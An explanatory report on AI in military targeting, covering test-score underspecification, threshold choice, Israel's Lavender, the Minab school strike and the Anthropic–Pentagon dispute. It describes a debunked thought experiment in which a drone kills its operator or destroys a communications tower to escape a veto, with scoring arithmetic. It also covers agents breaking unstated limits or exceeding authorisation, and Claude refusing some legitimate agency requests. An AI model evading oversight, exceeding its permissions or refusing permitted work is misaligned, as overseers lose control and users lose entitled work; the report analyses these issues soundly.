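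Suppose every launcher in the training images has launch tubes and stands on muddy ground. One model may learn to rely on the tubes and another on the mud. Both get perfect scores on held-out images, where tubes and mud also appear together. But the second model misses launchers on dry roads and may flag a tractor on a muddy farm. The company cannot tell the models apart by their test scores, so chance determines which one it delivers.

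D'Amour and colleagues trained the same image classifier 50 times, changing only the random seed, an arbitrary number that sets details such as the starting weights. On the ordinary test, the models averaged 75.9 per cent correct, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the pictures, the average fell to 19.7 per cent and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A model's rank on the ordinary test did not reliably predict its rank on the pixelated one. Any two models disagreed on 16 per cent of the ordinary pictures, and on 51 per cent of a set showing everyday objects in unusual settings. A larger classifier, trained on far more data, did better on average, but its results still varied with the seed.

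Their medical experiment more closely resembles giving a targeting system a new sensor. They trained ten versions of a model that detects eye disease in photographs of the retina, then tested them on images from a type of camera absent from the training data. Accuracy varied more between versions on these images than on the standard test. The difference was unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.007), although there were only 287 images from the new camera.

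A good result on a weapon's acceptance test therefore does not show which features the model relies on. Retraining can also change a limit by accident. If a contractor retrains its model with a few hundred new images, the new version may match the old one's score but behave differently around ambulances. D'Amour and colleagues conclude that developers should test explicitly for every behaviour they require. They also found that models with the right behaviour need not score any worse on ordinary tests, so buyers who insist on it might give up little performance.

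Later research gives less reason to trust small differences in test scores. According to a calculation in *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025), if scores vary by 1 per cent between random seeds, a lead of about 1 per cent is very likely to be illusory, however large the test set is. Researchers would need a lead of more than 3 per cent to be confident that one method was better. The calculation concerns medical images, and the study calls for large experiments to confirm the extent of the problem. An army could be misled by such a small lead into buying one target-recognition model when another was better at rejecting protected objects.

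### Choosing the threshold

A model produces scores, and somebody must decide how high a score has to be before the system flags an object as a target. Suppose a camera surveys 10,000 objects, of which 100 are lawful targets. At the chosen threshold, the model detects 95 per cent of the targets and wrongly flags 1 per cent of everything else:

- Correct flags: 0.95 × 100 = 95
- Wrong flags: 0.01 × 9,900 = 99
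- Share of flags that are correct: 95 / (95 + 99) ≈ 49 per cent

The model finds 95 per cent of targets and falsely flags 1 per cent of other objects. Both figures could honestly appear in the brochure, but there are 99 other objects for every target, so just over half of the model's flags are wrong. Raising or lowering the threshold changes these results. The figures in the first and last rows below are also invented, but the pattern is typical.

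| Threshold | Targets flagged | Targets missed | Other objects flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 70 | 30 | 10 | 88% |
| Middle | 95 | 5 | 99 | 49% |
| Low | 99 | 1 | 495 | 17% |

Moving from the high threshold to the middle one finds 25 more targets and flags 89 more objects that nobody may lawfully attack. No fact about the model determines whether that exchange is acceptable. If p is the probability that an object is a lawful target, a is the harm of attacking a protected object and b is the harm of letting a target go, then attacking does less expected harm than holding fire when (1 − p) × a is less than p × b. Rearranging gives

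p > a / (a + b)

With a threshold of 0.5, a common default in software, a wrongful attack counts as exactly as bad as a missed target. With a threshold of 0.95, it counts as 19 times as bad. The law of war provides no such ratio, and commanders would probably refuse to name one, but any system that attacks above a fixed score has one built in. A programmer who sets the threshold to get a good test result has therefore made a targeting decision, perhaps without knowing it.

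A threshold that suits one place may be reckless to use in another. If only 10 of the 10,000 objects are lawful targets, the same model at the middle threshold flags about 10 of them and 100 others, so only 9 per cent of its flags are correct. The formula also requires p to be a true probability, and it can stop being one under new conditions. D'Amour and colleagues compared the scores from two of their retinal models with how often patients had the disease. The relationship was nearly the same for both models on familiar cameras but differed markedly on the new camera.

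Decision-support systems that score targets also need a threshold, even though people can review their flags before anyone attacks. One example is Israel's Lavender, which reportedly scored people in Gaza as possible militants.

### Specification gaming

Training can also produce a model that meets its stated objective but defeats the purpose, which researchers call *specification gaming*. Suppose the company in the threshold example trains its model to maximise the share of objects classified correctly. The model at the middle threshold makes 104 mistakes (5 missed targets and 99 wrong flags), so it classifies 98.96 per cent of objects correctly. A model that never flags anything misses all 100 targets but makes no other mistakes, so it scores higher, at 99 per cent, despite being useless. An army would notice at once that the weapon never attacked, but a model that scores well by attacking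 too much may be harder to catch.

Many people heard a more alarming example in 2023, after Colonel Tucker "Cinco" Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, spoke at a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London in May. According to the society's original summary, which Willison (2023) reproduced, an AI-enabled drone in a simulated test had to destroy anti-aircraft missile sites, with a human making the final decision on each attack. Training had rewarded the drone for destroying the sites, and when the operator refused permission, it attacked the operator. DroneXL (2023) quoted Hamilton as explaining that "it got its points by killing that threat". Aviacionline also reported that the drone then destroyed the communication tower the operator used to call it off.

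No such test took place. Hamilton told the society that he "misspoke", according to a news report of 3 June carried in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *US colonel causes stir over potential challenges when using generative AI* (2023). Daily Kos' *AI Drone Operator Frags Its Commanding Officer* reproduces the society's correction, which describes the story as a thought experiment from outside the military. The correction quotes Hamilton as saying "We've never run that experiment" and adds that the Air Force had not tested any armed AI in this way, in reality or in simulation. Hamilton still considered the outcome plausible.

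The story is therefore not evidence of how military drones behave, but its logic is easy to check. Suppose a simulated drone earns 10 points for each site it destroys and finds ten sites, and the operator forbids attacks on four of them. A drone that obeys earns 60 points, while one that first silences the operator earns 100. If the designers deduct 50 points for killing the operator, a drone that does so earns 50, but one that destroys the communications tower instead still earns 100. The penalty discourages one way of escaping control, but the drone can still score more by escaping than by obeying. A better objective would award no points for any site destroyed without explicit approval, so the drone would gain nothing by silencing the operator. This objective might also have a flaw, since it would reward the drone for presenting targets in whatever way won the most approvals.

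Training could produce this behaviour only if the simulator included the operator and the tower as things the drone could attack, and the drone tried attacking them. Many simulators leave such things out. This makes the behaviour less likely to emerge in training, but it also means training would not teach the drone to avoid attacking the operator or the tower.

### Instructions and permissions

Designers can write limits for large language models, the technology behind chatbots, in plain words. An *agent* built on such a model can search databases, run programs and send messages as well as write text. If an agent prepares target files, its designers might instruct it to use only approved intelligence sources. The instruction becomes part of the text the model processes, and makes forbidden actions less likely but not impossible. A *permission*, by contrast, is a rule that separate software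 enforces. If the agent requests a database outside the approved list, the software blocks the request, whatever the model has written.

The difference grows with use. If an agent disregards an instruction in only one of every 1,000 relevant actions, the chance that it does so at least once in 5,000 actions is

1 − 0.999<sup>5000</sup> ≈ 99.3 per cent

An instruction also covers only what its author remembered to write. *AM-Bench* (2026) tested agents on tasks with some of the information missing or ambiguous. When the goal was unclear, the completion rate fell by 57.2 percentage points, partly because some agents stopped to ask for the information they needed. When the constraints were unclear, completion fell by only 2.1 points, but compliance with the constraints fell by 73 points. Users would quickly notice a missing goal because the work didn't get done. When a constraint was missing,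 the agent usually finished the job and broke the rule, and a list of completed tasks wouldn't show the violation. Written constraints are still worth having, since agents complied far more often when the instructions stated them clearly.

*Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) found a similar pattern in the maintenance of computer systems. It tested five widely used agent configurations on 69 families of tasks based on real incidents, varying how clearly the instructions identified the goal and the object to act on. Vague instructions led agents to act on the wrong object or do more than the user had authorised. Cues about how far a mistake's damage could spread had only a weak effect on the agents.

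Asking the same model several times does not reliably expose the gap either. *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (2026) removed information from simple programming tasks and had language models write ten programs for each. All ten programs behaved identically for between 50 and 73 per cent of the incomplete tasks in one collection, depending on the model and the version of the tasks. In these cases the model had settled on a single reading of the task, so comparing its programs would not have revealed that information was missing.

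None of these experiments involved weapons, and a military agent might have better instructions and closer supervision. The software tasks also had rules that a computer could check. Permissions can enforce limits of that kind, such as an approved list of databases, a search area or a required signature, if the agent cannot change the permissions. They must also be narrow, because an agent allowed to edit every target file can edit the wrong one. But permissions cannot block an attack on a surrendering soldier unless the system, or a person watching, can recognise that he is surrendering.

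## What happened to targeting limits in Gaza and Iran?

Armies often rely on people to catch the mistakes of decision-support systems. The software proposes a target, but a person still orders the attack and has a chance to notice that a suspect is a fireman or that a barracks has become a school. In Gaza, Israeli officers reportedly spent about 20 seconds on each person marked as a militant by a program called Lavender. In Iran, American missiles destroyed a school that US intelligence still classified as a military site.

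### From nomination to strike

Procedures vary between armies, but a planned attack normally goes through six steps, and someone may find a reason to stop it at each one.

| Step | What should stop a bad attack | How the limit can lapse |
|---|---|---|
| Nomination: an analyst proposes a target | Weak evidence that it is military | The evidence is years old, or consists of a model's score |
| No-strike check | An entry for a protected place | Nobody has listed the place |
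| Estimate of civilian harm | An estimate above the permitted number | The estimate assumes that only soldiers are present, or commanders have raised the number |
| Legal advice | A lawyer's objection | The lawyer sees only the nominating analyst's file |
| Approval | A commander's doubts | The commander has seconds to decide, or has approved a whole class of targets in advance |
| Strike | A last look at the target | Nobody is watching when the weapon arrives |

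These steps work best when the reviewers draw on different information. Suppose a record wrongly describes a site as military, and each of four reviewers has a one-in-five chance of missing the error. If they check independently, the chance that all four miss it is 0.2<sup>4</sup> = 0.0016, or one in 625. If they all rely only on that record, they will all be misled together, and the chance remains one in five even though the file still carries four signatures.

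Software can increase this dependence. Palantir's Maven Smart System, the main American targeting software, combines more than 150 data inputs into one picture. According to *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (Los Angeles Times, 2026), it now sits between the first intelligence inputs and the later reviews. Air Force Times reports that it also classifies targets and recommends weapons. A commander using Maven may therefore see the target, the supporting intelligence and the proposed weapon through a single program.

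### Lavender and the definition of a militant

The fullest account of Lavender is +972 Magazine's *'Lavender'* (2024), an investigation by the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham, who interviewed six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They described a machine-learning system that gave almost every person in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to belong to the armed wings of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. In the first weeks of the war that began in October 2023, it marked up to 37,000 people as suspected militants.

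Lavender was one of several systems, including Habsora, which proposed buildings to bomb. According to The Conversation's summary of the reporting, another system, called Where's Daddy?, tracked people whom Lavender had marked and alerted the military when they went home, often to their families.

Lavender learned to identify militants from data on people already known to the army, including whom they contacted and how often they changed phones. One of Abraham's sources said the developers had used the term "Hamas operative" loosely and included civil defence workers in the training data. A model trained on such data may treat a rescue worker's pattern of calls as evidence that the worker is a militant. Other people wrongly marked reportedly included relatives of militants, men who shared a militant's name and people using a phone that had once belonged to a militant.

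The officers put Lavender's error rate at about 10 per cent, because intelligence staff had checked a random sample of several hundred marked people by hand and found that about 90 per cent were affiliated with Hamas. After this check, about two weeks into the war, the army gave officers sweeping approval to adopt Lavender's lists. If 10 per cent of 37,000 people were wrongly marked, that would be 3,700 people. With a sample of 300, for example, the 95 per cent range for that estimate would be roughly 2,400 to 5,000. Nobody has shown how many of the wrongly marked people the army attacked.

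The 10 per cent figure probably also understates the problem. If the staff who checked the sample used the same loose definition as the developers, they would have counted a civil defence worker as a correct result. The figure measures how often Lavender departed from the army's definition of an operative, but not how far that definition departed from the legal one. The size of the list also depended on the score at which the army counted someone as a militant. Lowering that score adds civilians as well as fighters, as in the earlier threshold calculation.

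### Twenty seconds and twenty civilians

The officers said nobody required them to examine why Lavender had marked someone or to look at the underlying intelligence. One said people often served only as a "rubber stamp" and that he spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, mainly to confirm that the target was male. Since the armed wings had no women in their ranks, this check could catch a woman marked by mistake, but not a policeman mistaken for a fighter.

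Such a short check is appealing because it saves time. A team of 20 officers could get through 37,000 names in about ten hours if they spent 20 seconds on each, but would need 77 days of work around the clock if they spent an hour on each. An army that wants thousands of new targets a week has to accept short checks, hire many more analysts or attack fewer people.

Commanders also raised the number of civilians they were willing to kill. According to +972 Magazine's sources, the army had previously permitted no civilian deaths when it attacked low-ranking militants. In the early weeks of the war, it permitted 15 or 20 for each junior militant whom Lavender had marked, and on several occasions more than 100 for a senior commander. The army often used unguided bombs against junior militants to save expensive precision weapons for more important targets.

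The New York Times later investigated the same rules, interviewing more than 100 soldiers and officials and reviewing military records (*Israel Loosened Its Rules to Bomb Hamas Fighters, Killing Many More Civilians*, 2024). It found that an order of 7 October 2023 had allowed officers to risk up to 20 civilian lives in each strike, including those on the lowest-ranking fighters. In earlier wars the limit had rarely reached ten. A second order the next day limited the total put at risk to 500 civilians a day, but the high command lifted that limit two days later.

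The daily cap limited the total number of civilians put at risk each day. Twenty-five strikes that each endangered 20 civilians would use up a daily allowance of 500. Without the daily cap, every strike could stay within its own limit while the total grew with the number of targets, and Lavender produced targets very quickly. The Times also reported that the army tightened some rules from November 2023, and halved the number of civilians officers could endanger when attacking low-ranking militants who posed no immediate threat.

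### Israel's denials, and what the software lacked

The Israeli military denied using any AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone was a militant. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people eligible for attack. It said its directives required analysts to examine each target independently, and that it did not carry out strikes when the expected harm to civilians was excessive. In response to the Times, it acknowledged changing its rules of engagement after 7 October but said its forces had acted lawfully.

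This disagreement is partly about words, since a database that gives each person a score can work as a list of suspects whatever its owner calls it. The disagreement about independent examination is more substantial, though both sides could be right if a directive required an examination and officers under pressure skipped it. Records of how long officers spent on each file would help settle this, but the military hasn't published any.

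The six officers' accounts deserve to be taken seriously because they broadly agree, but the officers were anonymous and may not have seen how other units worked. +972 had shared their accounts with the Guardian (Fortune, 2024), so the newspaper's reports in the same week are not independent confirmation. The best-supported claim is that the military loosened its limits on civilian deaths. The Times confirmed this from other interviews and from records, and the military admits that its rules changed. The 10 per cent error rate comes only from Abraham's sources.

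If these accounts are right, commanders relaxed some limits and the software lacked others.

| Limit | What reportedly happened | Source of the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Attack only senior militants in their homes | Extended to all ranks | Commanders' decision |
| Examine the intelligence on each person | Reduced to a check of the person's sex | Commanders' decision |
| Keep civilian deaths per strike very low | Raised to as many as 20, and sometimes over 100 | Commanders' decision |
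| Mark only members of armed groups | Civil defence workers included in the training data | Developers' definition |
| Identify the right person | Phones had changed hands | Missing data |
| Know who is in the house now | Occupancy estimated for the neighbourhood, and some targets had already left | Missing data and delay |

Better software would not have helped with the first three. Even with a more accurate Lavender, the military would still have bombed family homes at night if the rules allowed it. Stricter commanders would have helped somewhat with the last three, because a longer check might have revealed that a phone had a new owner. But no rule about permitted deaths can work properly if the estimate of how many people are in the building is wrong, because a commander may sincerely apply a limit of 15 deaths to a house where 40 people are sheltering.

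### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli air campaign against Iran, missiles struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern town of Minab. The school stood beside a compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's armed forces. According to the Los Angeles Times, two American Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the building and its grounds.

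Estimates of the death toll have converged. Early reports in Iranian state media gave 168 dead, and Iran's ambassador to the United Nations in Geneva said 150 students had died, according to Stewart and Ali's *Pentagon believes U.S. struck Iran girls elementary school, killing 150*, published by Reuters. In April the local prosecutor lowered the total to 156: 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a pharmacy technician and a six-month-old fetus. Airwars (2026), which investigates civilian casualties, has identified at least 157 dead by name, 123 of them children aged 13 or younger. Its earlier minimum was 152 because it counts names supplied by a government only after independent sources support them.

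Some commentators at first doubted the Iranian figures. A journalist quoted in Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school* (2026) asked why 65 boys would be in a girls' school. An Iranian news agency, cited by Airwars, explained that boys had classes on the ground floor and girls on the floor above. The list of names is now better evidence for the total than any official announcement, and American officials also put the toll above 150.

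The missiles appear to have hit the buildings planners chose, but people had misidentified one of those buildings before the strike. Satellite images showed damage to half a dozen other buildings in the compound, and the imagery specialist Jeffrey Lewis told NPR (2026) that the images indicated "very precise targeting".

### An old entry and an unread note

The school building had once been part of the compound. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that a wall had separated the two for about a decade. Commercial satellite images described by the Los Angeles Times show that the new walls and entrances were complete by 2017. An image from 2018 shows a football pitch and play markings on the ground. The school also had a public website.

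An American intelligence analyst noticed the changes in 2019 and recorded them in a digital tool that wasn't connected to the database the military uses to develop targets, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, a summary of earlier press reports. Officers reviewed the building several times afterwards, but nobody corrected its entry in the database. The database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual data entry, and its automated replacement is years late.

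The Decoder adds, citing The New York Times, that the imagery used for the target was seven years old. If so, it dated from about 2019, after the walls had gone up and the play markings had appeared, so it may already have contained the evidence. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* offers a possible explanation: reviewers who did not compare recent images with earlier ones would have had little reason to doubt the site's military label. It is unclear whether anyone asked for such a comparison.

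No public finding so far establishes whether the school was on the no-strike list. If it was missing, a correctly performed check would have found nothing, because the list's maintainers could add the building only after learning it was a school. If it was listed, one American database described the site as protected while another described it as a target, and no person or program reconciled them. A rule requiring a fresh review of every target within some distance of a listed school would catch a conflict between databases, but not a school missing from the list.

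American doctrine also provides for "target vetting", a check of the intelligence behind a target, which The Decoder describes as optional. A former senior intelligence official called it unthinkable that a commander would skip this step for the opening strikes of a campaign. US Central Command (Centcom), which ran the attack, did review targets beforehand, but it is unclear whether it formally vetted them. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once led the Pentagon's Project Maven, said a command had no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence.

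### What the investigation has found

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced in March that a general from outside Centcom would lead a formal investigation. Officials involved in the inquiry told the Los Angeles Times that they had found many smaller failures rather than one catastrophic decision. They pointed to old intelligence, pressure to finish target lists quickly, cuts to civilian-protection staff and too much reliance on AI. The administration had demanded an overwhelming first blow, and American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours.

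These recollections come from unnamed people who said they could share only some information, so the final report may differ from them. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* carries a Bloomberg account that cites flawed intelligence, outdated imagery and over-reliance on AI. The two articles probably draw on the same interviews, so their agreement about old intelligence and reliance on AI is weak corroboration.

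By October 2026, the report had been nearly complete for months. Hegseth's advisers told Pentagon staff they intended to withhold it until at least after the November midterm elections, while a Pentagon official said the investigation was continuing. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* relays a CNN report that the military had also delayed a separate intelligence review. Both houses of Congress have drafted provisions to force disclosure. No release had been reported by early December.

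The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility. In September UN investigators found reasonable grounds to consider the attack a war crime, and wrote that the American failure to verify the target "went beyond negligence". The Pentagon declined to comment on their report.

### Did AI choose the school?

Maven handled the school as it handled other targets. Officials say that staff entered the site into the system with its old label and that the system listed it among the recommended targets for the first day. Preparing such lists used to take hours, but with Maven much of that work took several minutes. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that senior officials credited the system with helping to identify top-priority targets and choose weapons. According to press reports, Maven included Claude, Anthropic's language model.

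None of this shows that AI mistook a school for a naval base. People had classified the site years before the war, and the error had gone uncorrected since at least 2019. A planner with a paper list could have made the same mistake. Semafor's sources blamed people rather than AI, and a Palantir spokesperson said the company was not responsible for the underlying data and that there was no evidence its software was at fault.

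Officials do describe misplaced trust in Maven. Some Centcom staff expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, although it isn't clear why. Suppose that 2 per cent of target entries are wrong. If a program flags 90 per cent of the wrong entries and gives no false warnings, only about 0.2 per cent of the unflagged entries are wrong. If the program can't flag errors, the figure is still 2 per cent. Staff who wrongly assume that it can will underestimate the chance that an unflagged entry is wrong by a factor of about ten.

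At Centcom, some staff seem to have treated the lack of a warning as reassurance, whereas Abraham's sources described officers in Gaza accepting a recommendation that a person was a militant. Telling staff to question the software's recommendations would do little to stop them relying on missing warnings, because when no warning appears there is nothing to question. They need to know which checks the program performs. People familiar with Palantir's contracts said that the government kept primary responsibility for data quality, and that users often understand such a tool differently from how the contract describes it.

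Palantir has since given Maven a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target for reasons to disqualify it. A person familiar with the work said it had already caught some anomalies. Several targeting experts also want software to compare targets with public sources such as Google Maps. Such a comparison might well have saved the school in Minab, which operated openly. An enemy could try to exploit the check by labelling a base as a school on a public map, so the software should refer the target to a person when the sources disagree, and that person would need time to investigate.

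### The people who used to look for civilians

The Pentagon had employed specialists to raise such questions. It adopted a civilian-harm action plan in 2022, after a drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians in 2021 and the press investigated other attacks. Just Security describes more than 100 measures over four years, among them teams at the regional commands to study where civilians lived and worked. The Pentagon assigned about 200 people to this mission, according to ProPublica, including roughly 30 at a new Civilian Protection Center of Excellence.

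The second Trump administration reversed course in early 2025. Stars and Stripes (2025) reported that officials received an order on the administration's first day to plan the center's closure, though formally closing it required congressional approval. *Army Eliminates Office for Minimizing Civilian Deaths on Battlefields* (2025) reported that the Army had folded the center into other policy offices by June. One official called this streamlining, and another called it "strategic sidelining". The Intercept (2026) reported that the center shrank from 40 people in January 2025 to nine by year's end. The Pentagon also scrapped a database of civilian-harm records and began developing an AI assistant to speed up assessments.

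The cuts removed about 90 per cent of staff across several teams, leaving fewer than 20 people. Centcom's team went from ten people to one. If a basic review of a target takes an hour, one person would need 125 eight-hour days for 1,000 targets, and ten people would need 12 or 13. Planners usually prepare the first strikes of a campaign in advance, so ten people might have had time to review the riskiest sites.

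No civilian-harm specialist reviewed the Minab site. Officials attributed this partly to the cuts and partly to a decision to leave the team out of planning. Such reviews had become routine but were never mandatory, which made them easy to drop. Nobody knows whether a review would have saved the school. A specialist mapping the neighbourhood might have found the school in minutes, or might have accepted the database label as everyone else did.

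Thompson, Beckerle and Moffett (2026), in *From Promise to Peril*, argue that dismantling these procedures contributed to more civilian casualties. That is plausible, but the United States also began a large war in the same period, which would have raised casualties anyway. Defense One's *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* (2026) reports that Hegseth consulted top commanders before the cuts and was advised to keep the program. It also reports that the reaction to recent deaths may lead to a partial restoration. In October Centcom met with experts and allies to discuss reducing civilian harm.

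### The targeting doctrine of April 2026

In April 2026, during the Minab investigation, the Pentagon approved a new version of the doctrine on how American forces choose targets. The document is unclassified, but the Pentagon did not announce or publish it. Bloomberg News obtained a copy.

A new chapter on the future of targeting envisages "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It contrasts this with current practice, in which a person initiates actions, and suggests that the speed of future warfare may require "completely autonomous systems". These passages describe an expected future and don't authorise any particular weapon. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself.

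The change from initiating to monitoring could still matter a great deal. Suppose software proposes 60 attacks an hour and an officer can examine 20. If each attack needs the officer's approval, the other 40 wait. If the software acts unless the officer objects, those 40 go ahead unexamined, and the officer's review no longer protects civilians from them. The passages Bloomberg quoted do not specify what a system should do when its human monitor has not responded.

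The paper recognises some of these dangers. It warns against "over-reliance on AI output without human oversight", and an appendix on the history of automation in targeting adds that automation does not replace human thinking. Commanders remain responsible for complying with the law of war and the rules of engagement. The paper also predicts that AI will help with the kind of failure seen at Minab, by comparing data from several sources to test whether the data is true. This requires the sources to be connected, and the analyst's 2019 note was in a system that the target database could not reach.

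The doctrine also contains new text on reducing civilian harm. It is unclear whether the war in Iran influenced it, and a Joint Staff spokesperson attributed the revisions to a process lasting several years. By then Centcom had one person left on its civilian-harm team. The doctrine states that relying exclusively on AI raises "serious moral and legal dilemmas" and requires "unambiguous ethical guidelines", but it does not provide any.

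## Do AI companies' use restrictions survive military adoption?

Maven, the software that listed the school in Minab as a target, reportedly included Claude, a language model made by Anthropic. Anthropic's use restrictions, the limits it places on what customers may do with its model, forbid the armed forces to use Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. Neither restriction seems to have applied to Maven's target lists, because people still ordered the attacks. But in the week before the strike, the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic drop both restrictions, and when Anthropic refused, the Pentagon moved to expel it. How well use restrictions hold depends largely on where the AI company puts them.

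### Four places to put a restriction

A use restriction in a contract is a promise by the customer. The company may never learn that the customer has broken it unless the contract allows inspections or someone discloses the breach. Both sides must agree to change the restriction, though either may have a right to end the contract.

A company writes a usage policy for many customers at once, and they must accept it to use the model. The company can change the policy for new customers at any time. Whether the changes bind existing customers depends on their contracts.

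A company can also train the model to refuse certain requests but, like written instructions, this training does not guarantee that the model will refuse them. Users see each refusal, though perhaps nobody will notice if the model wrongly complies.

Whoever runs the computers that host the model can record requests, block them or close an account. The AI company can therefore see and stop a breach of its restrictions if it runs the computers itself, but not if the military runs them.

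Since March 2025 the Pentagon has used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work, on platforms run by Anthropic's partners. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California described how it works in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), relying on evidence the government did not dispute.

| Restriction held in | Who can see a breach | Who can change it | Claude Gov |
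|---|---|---|---|
| Contract | The customer | Both sides together | Partners accepted the two bans by agreeing to the usage policy |
| Usage policy | The customer, and the company if it hosts the model | The company, for new customers | Looser than the commercial policy; Anthropic can't see how the Pentagon uses the model |
| Trained behaviour | The user | The company, by training a new model | Anthropic can't alter a model after delivery, and the Pentagon tests each new one |
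| Hosting service | Whoever runs the computers | Whoever runs the computers | A monitor scores requests for risk, but Anthropic can't see the scores and the monitor can't block anything |

Lin called the two bans "a purely contractual limit" that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing on the Pentagon's systems. If an officer had connected Claude Gov to a weapon, Anthropic would have found out only if somebody told it.

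It is less clear what the model itself would have refused. In 2025 Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, but the agency was using the commercial version, and Anthropic worked with its partners to fix the problem. PJ Media's *Claude's Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026), an opinion article, says court records also describe refusals involving threat assessments, classified documents and intercepted material about violence. Those refusals show that training can interfere with legitimate government work, but not that Claude Gov would have refused to help run an autonomous weapon.

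### From loosened terms to a blacklist

American intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Anthropic relaxed its terms for them to allow uses such as offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis, but kept the two bans. The Pentagon did not treat the bans as a danger at the time. It gave the company a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting and awarded it one of four AI agreements in July 2025.

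That autumn the two sides discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept its bans on autonomous warfare and mass surveillance. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth extended the demand to the whole industry. In a section headed "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism", his AI strategy ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every department contract for AI services.

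Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February. According to an Anthropic executive, whose account the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable. He then gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label usually meant for suppliers who might sabotage military systems. Alternatively, he might invoke the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without restrictions. Lin later observed that the first threat treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the second as essential.

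Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for the Pentagon and some others. Hegseth announced the designation and forbade military contractors to do any business with Anthropic. The war with Iran began a day later. Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), citing CNBC, reports that the Pentagon used Anthropic's models to support operations in Iran even after the talks collapsed.

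Hegseth signed the formal determination on 3 March. The following morning Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Amodei, sent him a draft contract with the comment "I think we are very close here". The two sides did not reach a deal. Two days later, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

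### What each side said

In his emails to Michael, Amodei defended the ban on lethal autonomous warfare by arguing that Claude was not yet reliable enough for it, given how grave a mistake might be. He defended the ban on mass surveillance partly on reliability too, since Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended, but he also argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He said the proposals came from the company's knowledge of its models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes", not from second-guessing military operations, and he repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

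Michael set out the government's case in a four-page memo on 2 March. He wrote that Anthropic's terms gave the company an "operational veto", that it could disable or alter Claude in the middle of an operation, and that it had asked for a role in approving operations. He also complained that its leaders had questioned a use of Claude during active operations and had become hostile in the press.

The claim about disabling Claude fared worst in the California case. Anthropic submitted evidence that it could not reach, change or shut down a delivered model, and the government offered nothing to rebut it. Its lawyers argued instead that Anthropic might "poison" a future version. Lin replied that many suppliers could try to slip unwanted functions into an update, and that the Pentagon tested new models before using them.

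If Michael's account is accurate, his complaint about approving operations is stronger than his complaint about questioning. He said that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders told him the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to get an exception to a ban. A crew with one minute to decide whether to fire on an incoming missile cannot wait for a company to answer a call. But Anthropic was apparently offering exceptions to its own ban, and Lin found no evidence that it had sought any other part in operational decisions. The complaint about questioning concerned a remark by an unnamed executive to a software supplier, and Amodei had told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to the use in question.

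In November, Michael told CNBC that Anthropic's terms ruled out "battlefield management applications" and weapons development, according to Freedom Bunker. Those restrictions are much broader than the two bans Anthropic held out for in the California record. Michael may have meant the stricter commercial terms. A ban on all weapons development would exclude Claude from far more of the defence industry than a ban on autonomous warfare.

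### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth had relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March. The law in the California case concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. Lin suspended the government's measures on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. She held that openly insisting on contract terms is not sabotage, and that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it in public. She also found procedural faults, including that Michael had written the risk assessment while negotiating with the company, although the Pentagon's own rules required it to come from its intelligence under secretary. She stressed that the Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier.

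The other case went to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit. In April it refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed financial harm to one company against interference with military procurement during a war. On 25 September they upheld the designation, two to one.

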